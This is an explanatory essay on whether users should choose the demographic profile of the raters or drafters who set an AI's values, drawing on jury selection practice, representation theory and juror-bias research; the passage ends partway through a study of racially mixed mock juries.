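# Should users choose the demographic profile of whoever sets their AI's values?

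## What is being chosen, and why juries are the comparison

AI systems that moderate comments, answer questions or review writing learn from people what counts as harmful, fair or polite. The people whose judgments a system follows, real or simulated, are its value source. Developers often reuse a dataset that someone else collected, so nobody picks these people with much care. But it is technically possible to pick them by demographic profile, a list of group traits such as race, sex, age, education, religion or political affiliation. Picking them to match the traits of a given person or group is called identity matching. Courts have heard disputes over a similar choice for centuries, because lawyers who remove potential jurors help decide whose judgment will count.

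In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) asked 18 moderators of online communities, most of them on the chat platform Discord, to imagine a new social media platform and choose a panel of twelve to judge its comments. After seeing a sample of the comments, each moderator could specify gender, race and political affiliation for each seat, for example giving one to a liberal Black woman and the next to an Asian man with no party. The researchers simulated the panels using a dataset of 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity by five raters (people paid or asked to judge texts or AI answers). Their software predicted how individual raters who fitted the seats would score a new comment. It drew 100 panels that matched each moderator's specification and took the middle result as the verdict. For the 16 moderators whose panels the researchers could analyse, an average of 13.6%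 of verdicts differed from those of an ordinary toxicity classifier.

Part of that difference may have nothing to do with demographics, because the two systems also made their predictions in different ways. The study also had no independent standard for judging whether the new verdict was better. But the case does show that a developer who declines to choose a demographic mix still ends up with one. The ordinary classifier had a panel too, made up of the raters behind it, who were 74% White when averaged over the dataset, a proportion no moderator had asked for.

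### How human judgments enter an AI

A person reads a text and scores it, from 0 to 4 in the toxicity dataset, and software learns from many such scores to predict the score of a new text. Raters often disagree, and developers commonly resolve this by majority vote before training starts, which overrides the views of smaller groups. Developers can make a demographic choice when they recruit raters or after they collect the ratings. *Jury Learning* selected from existing ratings, while *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) combined both methods, recruiting raters by demographic group in the United States and Britain and then adjusting the results to census figures.

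Such weights need their own justification. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, points out that equal weighting depends on how the groups are drawn, because splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. The moderators' form offered seven racial categories. One seat for each would give Pacific Islanders as much say as White Americans, and a form that listed Chinese, Indian and Filipino people separately would triple the Asian seats. Weighting also cannot represent a group that the dataset never included.

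Chatbots learn largely from comparisons. A paid rater sees two answers and records the better one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how these labels become the targets for a reward model, a second system that learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The demographic choice is again made when raters are recruited, but its effect is harder to see because a single reward model blends everybody's preferences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an implicit averaging that favours the majority. Whether the raters are devout Muslims or libertarians, they can also only rank the answers that the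 developer gives them.

Some companies write their principles down. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trains them with a document it calls a constitution. Claude itself produces training material from this document, including rankings of possible answers, so the human judgment comes mostly from the drafters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three further people and "several Claude models", along with many other contributors. Outsiders can also contribute. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those a model derived from the company's rulebook, the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Where they differed, staff turned some of the differences into amendments, postponed others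 and rejected the rest. A company could choose either its drafters or its advisers by demographic profile, but only the drafters would decide the final text.

Instructions at the time of use come last, and they take almost no effort. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The defaults include tone, depth, format and point of view. Within the hard rules, then, a user can ask a chatbot to judge a joke as a sixty-year-old Baptist woman from Texas would. Researchers call this sociodemographic prompting. The answer depends on what the model learned about such people in training, without any of them taking part, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a demographic phrase may trigger an exaggerated association. It is easy to check whether the answer changes, but checking whether it has moved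 closer to what those people think requires survey data.

### Real raters, simulated raters, voices and stated values

A user who asks for an AI "more like me" could be asking for any of several things.

One option is to use real raters who share the user's traits. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, already lets clients filter people by traits including sex, age, ethnicity, political affiliation and religious affiliation. Ali and colleagues used it to recruit 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on the ratings of women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. A model built this way rests on judgments that members of the group actually made, but the group may not share a view. On toxicity, agreement within each of the six groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is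 what chance would produce. Narrow profiles also match few raters. Of the 11,262 raters in the data on which Gordon and colleagues tested their system, 54 were conservative Hispanic men.

Simulated raters get around the shortage, but their link to real people is weaker. Sociodemographic prompting is the extreme case, since the simulation may rest on a demographic label alone. The twelve-seat panels fall between that and asking real people, because each seat held a prediction about an actual person who had scored at least 20 comments. Wu and Bodhwani stress the difference between a plausible synthetic persona and a respondent who was sampled and asked. They add that generating a thousand personas gives no estimate of how common any persona's views are.

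Choosing an AI's voice and manner is different from choosing who sets its values. ChatGPT users can pick a personality, and OpenAI says in its help pages that this changes the style and tone of the answers but not the safety rules or the model's abilities. An AI could speak in the accent of the user's home town and still apply a standard of offensiveness that came from raters on another continent. It could equally apply the standard of raters from the user's home town while speaking in a foreign accent, and that would be harder to notice.

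Finally, users can say what they value. Someone who tells a moderation tool to let swearing through and hide jokes about disability has made no claim about any group. The tool then doesn't have to infer the user's opinions from the average for people of the same age, sex and religion, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani also treat recorded judgments as stronger evidence of what people prefer than descriptions of who they are. But few people can list in advance everything they will object to, and identity matching is attractive partly because it seems to offer a way to fill in the rest.

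### Matching to whom?

Suppose a retired Catholic man belongs to an online forum made up mostly of young mothers, and he reports a comment by a Muslim student. Raters chosen to resemble the user would be older Catholic men, those chosen to resemble the person judged would be young Muslims, and those chosen to resemble the community where the system is used would be young mothers. The three panels might rule differently on the same comment.

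Matching to the user makes most sense when the result affects only the user, as with a filter on their own screen. Gordon and colleagues suggest a medical version, in which a doctor weighing treatments consults a simulated panel that reflects a particular patient's preferences about quality of life. OpenAI has said it might one day define several defaults for different value systems. Such a menu would become identity matching if its options were named after groups.

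Matching a jury to the person judged is ambiguous, because a comment has a writer and often also has people it is about. Gordon and colleagues mostly have the people it is about in mind. In one of their examples, six of the twelve seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women when a post mentions #metoo and to Black raters when it mentions #blm. But they also imagine an activist whose posts an AI has removed, and who wonders whether the raters behind it had different politics. A trial similarly has a defendant and a victim, and a jury that resembles one may be quite unlike the other.

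Gordon and colleagues illustrate representing a community with a hypothetical founder of a news-sharing network, who finds that a standard classifier keeps making decisions her members dislike. She builds a panel that looks more like her membership, then invites members to test it and settle on a final version. This is perhaps the most familiar idea of representation, but a calculation in Wu and Bodhwani shows how it can mislead. Suppose a community has two equal groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other would remove a certain comment. The community figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates also gives 50%, so it matches the community as a whole while being wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

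### How an American jury is picked

Federal courts start by drawing names at random from voter lists, according to U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*. Where those lists do not yield a representative cross-section of the community, courts add other sources, such as lists of licensed drivers. People whose names are drawn fill in a questionnaire about their qualifications, and some later receive a summons. Those called for a trial form the jury pool. The fair cross-section requirement means that pools must come from the whole community, but it does not guarantee the make-up of any one jury.

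In the courtroom, the judge and the lawyers question the pool, a stage called voir dire. Lawyers can then ask the judge to remove a person for a stated reason to doubt that person's impartiality, which is called a challenge for cause. *The Jury Selection Process*, a guide for jurors from a court in Gallatin County, Montana, gives the example of a potential juror in a car-theft trial whose own car had been stolen the week before. Lawyers can make any number of these challenges, but the judge has to agree to each one.

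Each side can make a limited number of peremptory challenges without giving a reason. In federal cases, this right comes from a rule of procedure, not the Constitution, according to the opinion in Counsel Stack's *United States v. Paitsel*. That rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*, gives each side 20 challenges when the government seeks the death penalty. For other serious crimes, it gives the defence ten and the prosecution six.

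According to *Judge Brady*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's guide to one judge's criminal trials, the court calls 35 to 40 people and seats twelve jurors and two alternates. After challenges for cause, the prosecution and the defence take turns making one peremptory challenge at a time, and each side has one extra for the alternates. If they use them all, they remove 18 people without giving a reason, more than the 14 who stay.

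Nobody in this process can require that a jury include six women or three conservatives. Lawyers can only remove people, each side works against the other, and US courts limit removals based on race or sex. On the twelve-seat form, one person filled every seat by trait, with none of these checks. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that their simulated jurors do not deliberate. They propose that operators publish the make-up of their panels so that people with a stake can contest it, much as a lawyer can object in court that the other side removed a juror because of race or sex (a Batson challenge).

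Juries and raters also decide different kinds of questions. A jury finds the facts and applies the law as the judge explains it. Raters who score a comment for toxicity use their own idea of what toxic means, so their values can affect the result more. Jury research may therefore understate how much groups of raters would differ. But it is still the best long record available of people acting on the belief that a stranger's race, sex or politics shows how he or she will judge. Lawyers have relied on that belief at trial, researchers have tested it with simulated cases and real verdicts, and appeal courts have had to rule on when acting on it is unlawful.

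The dispute over AI raises the same issues. Do demographic traits predict moral judgments well enough for a profile to stand in for a set of values? Does matching whoever sets the AI's values to the user's identity increase perceived legitimacy (the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and deserves deference), or does it entrench bias? And where should choosing by demographic profile be forbidden, even to users who want it?

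## The arguments for and against matching, and what must be true for it to work

Political theorists debated whether representatives should resemble the people they speak for long before anyone asked this about software. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) set the terms of that debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four meanings of representing others: holding an office that voters can give and take away, standing for people as a symbol, resembling them (descriptive representation), and acting in their interests (substantive representation). Pitkin wanted people to choose representatives for what they do, and complained that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability". Voters can punish a senator for a vote, but not for being a woman or a farmer. Similarly, a rater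 whom a developer picks for being a Baptist is still a Baptist whatever scores she gives.

### What resemblance can add

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Mansbridge agreed that acting in people's interests comes first, but answered with a "contingent yes". Mansbridge counts people as descriptive representatives of a group if they share its experiences or its visible traits, so someone who has farmed is a descriptive representative of farmers. Skin colour matters largely as a sign of what a person has probably lived through. The "yes" covers disadvantaged groups in four situations: when distrust impairs communication with the dominant group, when their interests on an issue have not yet taken shape, when society has treated them as unfit to rule, and when few of them see the government as legitimate.

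Mansbridge illustrates distrust with the Equal Rights Amendment, a failed attempt to write equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. Birch Bayh, a sympathetic male senator, suggested wording based on the existing guarantee of equal protection. Campaigners rejected it as too weak, and one of Bayh's staff reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks they might have accepted the wording from a woman senator, and that it would very probably have saved the amendment. Nobody can test that, but Mansbridge also cites two studies that provide better evidence. Claudine Gay found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such effect. Resemblance apparently helps some groups communicate much more than others.

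Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, is the example for interests that have not taken shape. Another senator's amendment to a bill would have renewed a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun noticed, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. She had probably never mentioned the issue in her campaign, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it. They could only have guessed from her background how she would react.

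This part of Mansbridge's argument applies best to AI, because a rater with a history like the user's may catch an insult that others miss. But a rater cannot raise a new issue as Moseley-Braun did. The benefits to a group's standing also depend on people seeing who holds power, and few users know anything about the raters behind a chatbot. An argument about disadvantaged groups also doesn't support a user from the majority who wants a panel of people like himself.

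Some defenders of matching go further and hold that only people who have lived through something can understand it. Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that if outsiders cannot understand a group's perspective at all, a representative from the group cannot explain it to them either. It is more plausible that experience makes people quicker to notice certain things. That is a good reason to include some raters with the experience, but not to exclude everyone without it.

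### The freedom to choose an adviser

One argument for matching is that people already choose doctors, therapists and clergy partly for a shared background, without owing anyone a justification, and should be able to do the same with an AI. The closest theory is Mansbridge's selection model, from later work that the encyclopedia describes. Someone who needs an agent can either watch that agent closely and punish bad conduct, or pick one who already wants the same things. Picking well is more efficient when such an agent exists. This approach suits AI because no user could check the thousands of human judgments that went into it.

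The selection model still includes a form of accountability, in which the agent explains his or her actions and both sides can ask whether they still agree. A patient can do this with a doctor, but a user cannot question the raters whose scores trained a model, and any explanation the model gives is not the raters' own. The selection model also requires shared aims, and demographic traits are only clues to those. Mansbridge's 1999 article describes Black voters judging a candidate by accent, choice of words and body language as well as skin colour. A form with boxes for race, sex and party leaves out most of those clues.

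### Three objections and their best replies

One objection is that matching commits the ecological fallacy by judging individuals from group averages. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and the name to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946, but among individuals the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Individuals born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), yet regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (−0.619).

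Robinson's objection was about correlations, but it also applies to guessing one person's opinion from a group average, because an average leaves out how much the members differ. In his census figures, 16% of Black people and 3% of White people aged ten or over were illiterate. Assuming that a particular Black person could not read would still have been wrong more than four times out of five.

The best reply is that a developer doesn't need to be certain of a user's values. If the developer knows only the user's group, the group's average is at least as good a guess as everyone's average, and usually a little better. This is correct, so the strength of the objection depends on how much better the guess is and whether the developer could ask the user instead.

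Another objection is that matching encourages essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity. Mansbridge considers this the greatest drawback of reserving places for particular groups. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who ends up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones. A model trained on the pooled ratings of Latinos could likewise override minorities within the group, just as an ordinary model overrides the group itself. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge adds that descriptive representation draws citizens' attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from whether they are able and willing to promote good policies.

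Mansbridge's reply is to keep the arrangements fluid. She prefers temporary decisions by political parties to quotas in a constitution, and is fairly favorable toward cumulative voting, in which people can divide several votes among candidates who reflect different sides of themselves. She also wants several representatives from each group, because its members disagree. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she argues that people should adjust the effort they put into descriptive representation to the need for it. Software can be more fluid than any parliament, since a user could change the panel between questions. But if a menu offers a "Catholic" standard, every user who opens it learns that such a standard exists, including Catholics who disagree with it.

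Another objection to matching is that it insults people by treating them as specimens. The political scientist Jeffrey Abramson argued for abolishing peremptory challenges partly because they deny people a seat over their religion, national origin, age or occupation. In the extracts from his book in Twill's *We, the Jury* (2024), he observes that people whom lawyers remove often wonder what prejudice they were suspected of. *Justifying the Jury*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that because the jury relies on ordinary citizens being competent to judge, citizens gain an interest in "epistemic respect", or recognition of that equal competence. A developer that recruits a woman to supply "the female view" gives her a seat but does not fully show her that respect.

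Her position is still better than that of the removed juror, because she has agreed to the work and is paid for it. A group's absence can also insult its members. Mansbridge argues that when few women or Black people hold office, people learn to see them as unfit to rule. Asking a recruited rater for her own judgment adds no insult, but asking her what women think does.

### Jurors as delegates and jurors as deliberators

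Abramson (1994), in *We, the Jury*, contrasts two theories of what jurors are for. On the delegate theory, jurors speak and vote for their groups, so the verdict depends on who sits on the jury, and the best one can hope for is a fair balance of biases. On the deliberator theory, which Abramson defends, jurors start from different experiences but try to leave group loyalty behind and persuade one another. He wants to keep unanimous verdicts because they require a faction to convince the other jurors rather than outvote them.

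His own examples support both theories. In the trial of Erik Menendez for killing his parents, six male jurors favoured a murder conviction and six female jurors favoured manslaughter. In the trial of Lorena Bobbitt for wounding her husband, seven women and five men agreed that she was not guilty by reason of temporary insanity. Two famous trials cannot show which theory describes juries better.

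The deliberator theory must explain why a jury should be representative if each juror is already disinterested. Schwartzberg (2025) raises this question in *Impartial Jury and Democracy*, noting that nobody expects a judge who sits alone to be representative. Abramson answers, in the Twill extracts, that a jury without members of some group loses what they know, and that the remaining jurors express prejudice about the group more freely. He later called this combination "representative deliberation", and he holds that discussion works best when jurors come from different backgrounds.

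The legal scholar Heather Gerken has defended something closer to identity matching. In a state that is 35% Black, a jury that mirrored the population would have about four Black members out of twelve, and the majority could always outvote them. Random selection would give about 8% of juries a Black majority, which Gerken welcomes because it sometimes lets the minority decide. Abramson, in *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*, objects that taking turns at control suits legislatures but not juries, because jurors' first duty is to protect the rights of the people on trial.

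Raters usually work alone, and software combines their scores, so they can't persuade one another. The result resembles a count of delegates' votes whatever instructions the raters receive, but the instructions still matter. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* asks whether a juror should follow personal moral beliefs or apply the community's perspective. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to ask a rater "Does this offend you?" or "Would this offend people like you?" The second wording invites raters to report a stereotype of their own group.

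### A defendant is not a user

People have the strongest claim to choose their own adviser when the advice is about their own lives. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a sister, or how much to give to a church, can ignore the answer and will bear most of the consequences. A jury's verdict, by contrast, binds a defendant who did not choose the jurors, and the victim and the public also have a stake in it. A user who consults only elderly Methodists about her own retirement does not deprive anyone else of a public office or a fair hearing.

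But requests for advice often concern other people. A manager who asks whether an employee's joke deserves dismissal is more like a judge than a patient, and the employee had no say in who is on the panel. Even in private matters, people sometimes seek advice to hear from someone who sees things differently, and an adviser who agrees with them may repeat their mistake. So even for a user's own affairs, the case for matching is clearest when the aim is to predict what the user would think.

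### How much matching can gain

Suppose this is the aim, and everyone scores the same joke for offensiveness. Let V be the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean. A fraction s of that variance, called the between-group share, comes from differences between group averages. The rest, V(1 − s), is disagreement within groups.

If a user and an adviser are picked at random, their scores are independent and each has variance V, so their expected squared disagreement is V + V = 2V. If both are picked from the same group, they share its average, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the variance within the group remains, so the expected squared disagreement, averaged over all users, is 2V(1 − s).

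Averaging the scores of a panel of n independent advisers cuts the advisers' part of the variance to V/n, but the user's own part stays at V. The total is V(1 + 1/n) for an unmatched panel and V(1 − s)(1 + 1/n) for a matched one. The table gives results for a small and a large value of s.

| Value source | s = 0.03 | s = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| One random adviser | 2.00V | 2.00V |
| One matched adviser | 1.94V | 1.28V |
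| Twelve random advisers, averaged | 1.08V | 1.08V |
| Twelve matched advisers, averaged | 1.05V | 0.69V |

With s at 0.03, matching a single adviser removes 3% of the expected disagreement. Replacing that adviser with two random people removes 25%, and replacing them with twelve removes 46%. For one matched adviser to do as well as twelve random ones, s would have to be about 0.46.

Groups can differ noticeably even when s is only 0.03. For a yes-or-no question with two equal groups and an even split overall, s is the square of the gap between them, so a gap of 17 percentage points gives about 0.03. A newspaper would report that gap as a serious divide, yet a user would disagree with a random person 50% of the time and with a random member of their own group about 48.5% of the time. The larger value in the table, 0.36, matches the earlier example, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other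 would remove a comment.

However, each new adviser reduces disagreement by less than the one before, whereas matching removes the same fraction of it, s, at any panel size. If s is 0.03, matching a panel of 33 or more members reduces disagreement more than adding any number of random members could. A company with thousands of raters already has nearly all the benefit of size, so matching may be the larger improvement still available, though it would reduce disagreement by only 3%.

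### What the calculation assumes

The formulas treat advisers as random, independent draws from the population or the group. Volunteers from an online recruitment service may not be typical of either, and advisers who talk to one another are no longer independent. The formulas also count a two-point disagreement as four times as bad as a one-point disagreement, which favours compromise. If half the population scores a joke 0 and the other half scores it 4, a large panel will average 2. By this measure, the panel's average has half the error of a random adviser's score, although nobody scored the joke 2.

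Some of V is also inconsistency, since the same person may score the same joke differently on another day. If half of V were noise of this kind, a measured s of 0.03 would mean that groups account for 0.06 of the variance in people's settled opinions. The benefit of matching, as a share of what anyone could hope to predict, would double but still be small.

The most important weakness is that s is an average over all users, so it can hide a small group with unusual views. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of its members would remove a certain comment, against 30% of everyone else. Then s is only about 0.08, but a member of the group disagrees with a random person 64% of the time and with a random fellow member only 18% of the time. A larger unmatched panel cannot fix this, because its average only moves closer to the majority's view. For a member of the group, one matched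 adviser gives an expected squared disagreement of 0.18, while the average of even an unlimited number of random advisers gives 0.41. This is the strongest statistical argument for matching, and it fits Mansbridge's view that the need for resemblance depends on the group and the issue.

Large values of s are most likely where belonging to a group partly means accepting a rule, as when an observant Muslim asks whether a meal is permissible. They are also likely on questions that divide political parties, or where one group has experienced a particular form of abuse that others have barely heard of. Combining traits can raise s too, since young rural Catholics may agree more than Catholics in general, but every added trait leaves fewer real people to ask. Grouping people by their answers to a few similar questions could raise it further without using demographics. Only measurement can show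 how large s is for ordinary moral judgments, though lawyers relied on guesses about it at trial long before researchers tried to measure it.

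## Mock juries and the attempt to predict jurors

In early 1972 the US government tried seven antiwar activists in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on charges that included plotting to kidnap Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. The sociologist Jay Schulman and several other social scientists sympathised with the defendants and offered to help their lawyers choose a jury. They surveyed local people, worked out which traits went with sympathy for the defence, and gave the lawyers a demographic profile to use when questioning the jury pool. Their ideal juror was a female Democrat with no religious preference and a white-collar or skilled manual job. The jury deadlocked on the conspiracy charges, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal.

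This use of surveys and statistics to decide which jurors to remove became known as scientific jury selection. The Harrisburg trial usually gets the credit for starting it, although Fukurai, Butler and Krooth also list the 1968 trial of Huey Newton, a Black Panther leader, among the cases where lawyers used systematic methods. The early clients were mostly political defendants with volunteer helpers. But the research was expensive, and within a decade most buyers were law firms in disputes involving large companies. Commercial consultants now combine surveys with observation of potential jurors, according to *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*.

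### Does scientific jury selection work?

A verdict in the client's favour is poor evidence that the selection worked, because a trial has no control group, as FindLaw noted in a review of a book about the industry. The government's case in Harrisburg depended heavily on a paid informer, so a randomly picked jury might have split the same way. The consultant Jo-Ellan Dimitrius helped the defence choose the jury that acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but nobody knows what a different jury would have done. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, credited the method with "modest success" and with making lawyers and their clients feel more confident. That added confidence would keep consultants in business even if the method had no effect on verdicts.

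Researchers can get around the missing control group with mock juries, whose members judge a simulated case and report their votes. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, 156 mock jurors considered a real contested rape trial. The researchers tried to predict each juror's pre-deliberation vote from age, sex, ethnicity, education, parental status, experience of victimisation, several personality traits and acceptance of rape myths (false beliefs that tend to blame victims or excuse attackers). A model using all of these factors classified 64% of the votes correctly. The researchers fitted it to those same votes, so it would probably do worse with new jurors. Unless the votes were evenly split, always guessing the more common verdict would also beat 50%.

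A lawyer in court knows much less about a juror than these researchers did, and may be wrong about what the visible traits mean. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *The Role of Juror Demographics in Civil Trials*, found that lawyers in Florida civil trials removed jurors as if sex and race predicted verdicts in ways that did not match the actual outcomes.

### What predicts a juror's vote

A single experiment can make almost any trait look important, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Devine and Caughlin's *Do They Matter?* (2014) combined 464 effects from 272 studies of how personal characteristics relate to judgments of guilt. The average correlations ranged from zero to 0.22. Among jurors' traits, the strongest predictor was trust in the legal system, at 0.22, followed by authoritarianism (here, a tendency to value obedience and favour punishing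 people who break the rules), at 0.17. Jurors who scored higher on either trait were more likely to convict.

Squaring a trait's correlation with judgments of guilt gives the share of the variation in those judgments that the trait explains. Trust in the legal system explains 0.22², or about 5%, and authoritarianism explains about 3%. The other 95% or more comes from other differences between jurors, from the cases themselves and from chance.

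Demographic traits were worse predictors of verdicts. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions*, summarising the meta-analysis, notes that women were slightly more likely than men to convict, whatever the crime, but mainly among student participants. Sex seems to matter more in some sexual offence cases. In the study of 156 mock jurors, men's odds of voting guilty were about a third of women's after controlling for the other traits. If half the women in such a case voted guilty, about 25% of men with otherwise similar traits would do so. Yet *Juror characteristics on trial*, a review of this research, describes the evidence on sex as unclear even for sexual offences.

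*Intimate partner rape* cites early studies in which older jurors convicted more often, and others that found no such pattern. In the study of 156 jurors, age, ethnicity and education did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* dropped jurors' race from its analysis of 484 mock jurors because including it did not improve the fit.

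Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2001 review that found jurors' demographics had "weak and inconsistent effects", and a 2005 review that concluded people often "dramatically" overestimate the impact of demographics. The paper adds that race has stronger effects than other demographic traits, but that these effects depend on the crime, the victim, the judge's instructions and many other factors.

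### Why attitudes do better than demographics

Attitudes bear more directly on a juror's judgment than demographic traits do. Someone who trusts the police is more likely to believe an officer's testimony, whereas a person's age can affect the verdict only through something else, such as trust in the police. Suppose that age had a correlation of 0.2 with trust in the legal system and influenced verdicts only through that trust, which has a correlation of 0.22 with verdicts. The correlation between age and verdicts would then be 0.2 × 0.22, or 0.044, and age would explain about 0.2% of the variance. A demographic trait that works through several attitudes can predict verdicts better, but only if those attitudes all favor the same verdict.

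Jurors from the same demographic group may not share the same biases. Kemmelmeier (2005), in *The Effects of Race and Social Dominance Orientation*, measured how strongly 70 mock jurors favoured a hierarchy in which some social groups stand above others. On average, the defendant's race made no difference to their judgments, because White jurors at opposite ends of the scale were biased in opposite directions and the biases cancelled out. Seventy people is a small sample for a finding of this kind, but the study illustrates how a profile that specifies only "White" can miss both biases.

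This evidence favours asking users what they think over inferring it from their demographic profile, though a short questionnaire about general values would still fail to predict most of their judgments.

### A weak clue can still decide a panel's verdict

Majority voting can magnify small correlations, so who sits on a panel may matter even when jurors' traits predict their individual votes poorly. Suppose that half of a jury pool trusts the legal system and half does not, and that the pool as a whole splits evenly on a case. If the correlation between trust and voting to convict is 0.22, 61% of the trusting jurors would convict, against 39% of the others. Guessing a single juror's vote from trust would be right 61% of the time, only 11 percentage points better than tossing a coin.

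If a jury of twelve came entirely from one half of the pool, and each juror voted independently on the first ballot, the chance of a majority voting guilty would be 69% with trusting jurors and 14% with distrustful ones. For a jury drawn at random it would be 39%, which is below half because six-six ties are common. The first ballot matters because the side with the majority usually wins. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes a classic study of 225 trials in which that side won more than 90% of the time.

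A defence lawyer who replaced three trusting jurors with three distrustful ones would change the expected first ballot by 3 × 0.22, or about two-thirds of a vote. A developer, unlike a lawyer, can choose the whole panel and make it much larger. With a thousand raters from one group, the majority label on an evenly divided question would almost always be the one that group favours. A trait that only weakly predicts one user's opinion can therefore determine the AI's answer.

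This happens only on questions that split people fairly evenly. If 90% of the population would remove a comment, a large majority of each half would still remove it, even with a 10-point gap between the halves.

### Jurors and defendants of another race

A juror's race might matter less on its own than in relation to the defendant's. This version of the idea is closest to identity matching, since it predicts that people judge those who resemble them more gently. *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making* (Mitchell, Haw and colleagues, 2005) followed two earlier meta-analyses that disagreed about whether mock jurors show racial bias. Its analysis of verdicts pooled 34 studies with 7,397 participants and defined bias as judging defendants of another race more harshly than defendants of one's own.

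*Race, Ethnicity, and Culture in Jury Decision Making* (Hunt, 2015) reports a small but reliable effect of d = 0.09 for verdicts and d = 0.18 for recommended sentences. Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. When votes are evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a d of 0.09 amounts to four or five more guilty votes per hundred. Both effects were stronger among Black participants than among White participants.

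Devine and Caughlin later analyzed each pairing of juror and defendant race separately. White jurors were harsher on Latino defendants than on White ones (d = 0.22), and Black jurors were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones (d = 0.26). White jurors' judgments of Black and White defendants did not differ significantly on average. To compare these results with the correlations for attitudes, one can convert d into a correlation and then square it. If the two sets of judgments are equally large, the conversion is r = d/√(d² + 4).

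| Predictor of the judgment | Reported effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Juror's trust in the legal system | r = 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Juror's authoritarianism | r = 0.17 | 2.9% |
| White or Black defendant, Black jurors | d = 0.26 | 1.7% |
| Latino or White defendant, White jurors | d = 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Defendant of another race, sentences | d = 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Defendant of another race, verdicts | d = 0.09 | 0.2% |

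White jurors may still treat Black defendants unfairly even though studies find no average effect. Hunt suggests that White participants may take care not to look prejudiced when they know they are in a study. Another possible reason Hunt gives is that psychology samples contain many women, while studies of death penalty cases find stronger bias among White men. The averages also combine conditions designed to increase bias with others designed to reduce it.

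Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth, for instance, gave mock jurors summaries of a case in which the defendant was either White or Black. White jurors were harsher on the Black defendant when race played no part in the story, but not when the case was openly about race, apparently because the reminder led them to guard against prejudice. Even this pattern is not reliable. *Can explicit instructions reduce expressions of implicit bias* tested whether a judge's warning would reduce racial bias, but the usual bias did not appear, so there was little for the warning to reduce.

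*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* reports that the bias Mitchell and colleagues found was also larger when participants answered on a scale than when they chose between guilty and not guilty, and larger when they received no judicial instructions. Raters of online comments often answer on a scale and get no instructions from a judge. If the finding carries over, a clear written standard and a yes-or-no question might reduce the influence of raters' identities more easily than changing the raters would.

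### What changed when White jurors sat with Black jurors

All these figures describe jurors as separate individuals. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, studied what happens when jurors know they will have to talk to one another. He recruited 200 people eligible for jury service in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Of these, 121 were on jury duty at the county courthouse, and the others answered newspaper advertisements. He formed 29 six-person juries, 14 all White and 15 with four White and two Black members. He chose two Black jurors because a lone minority member often gives in or stays silent.

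Half of the juries first answered general questions about violent crime, while the other half answered questions about racism and their own prejudices. Everyone then watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which a Black man was charged with sexually assaulting White victims. The forensic evidence was consistent with his being the attacker but did not prove it. After hearing Michigan's jury instructions, participants voted in private and then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

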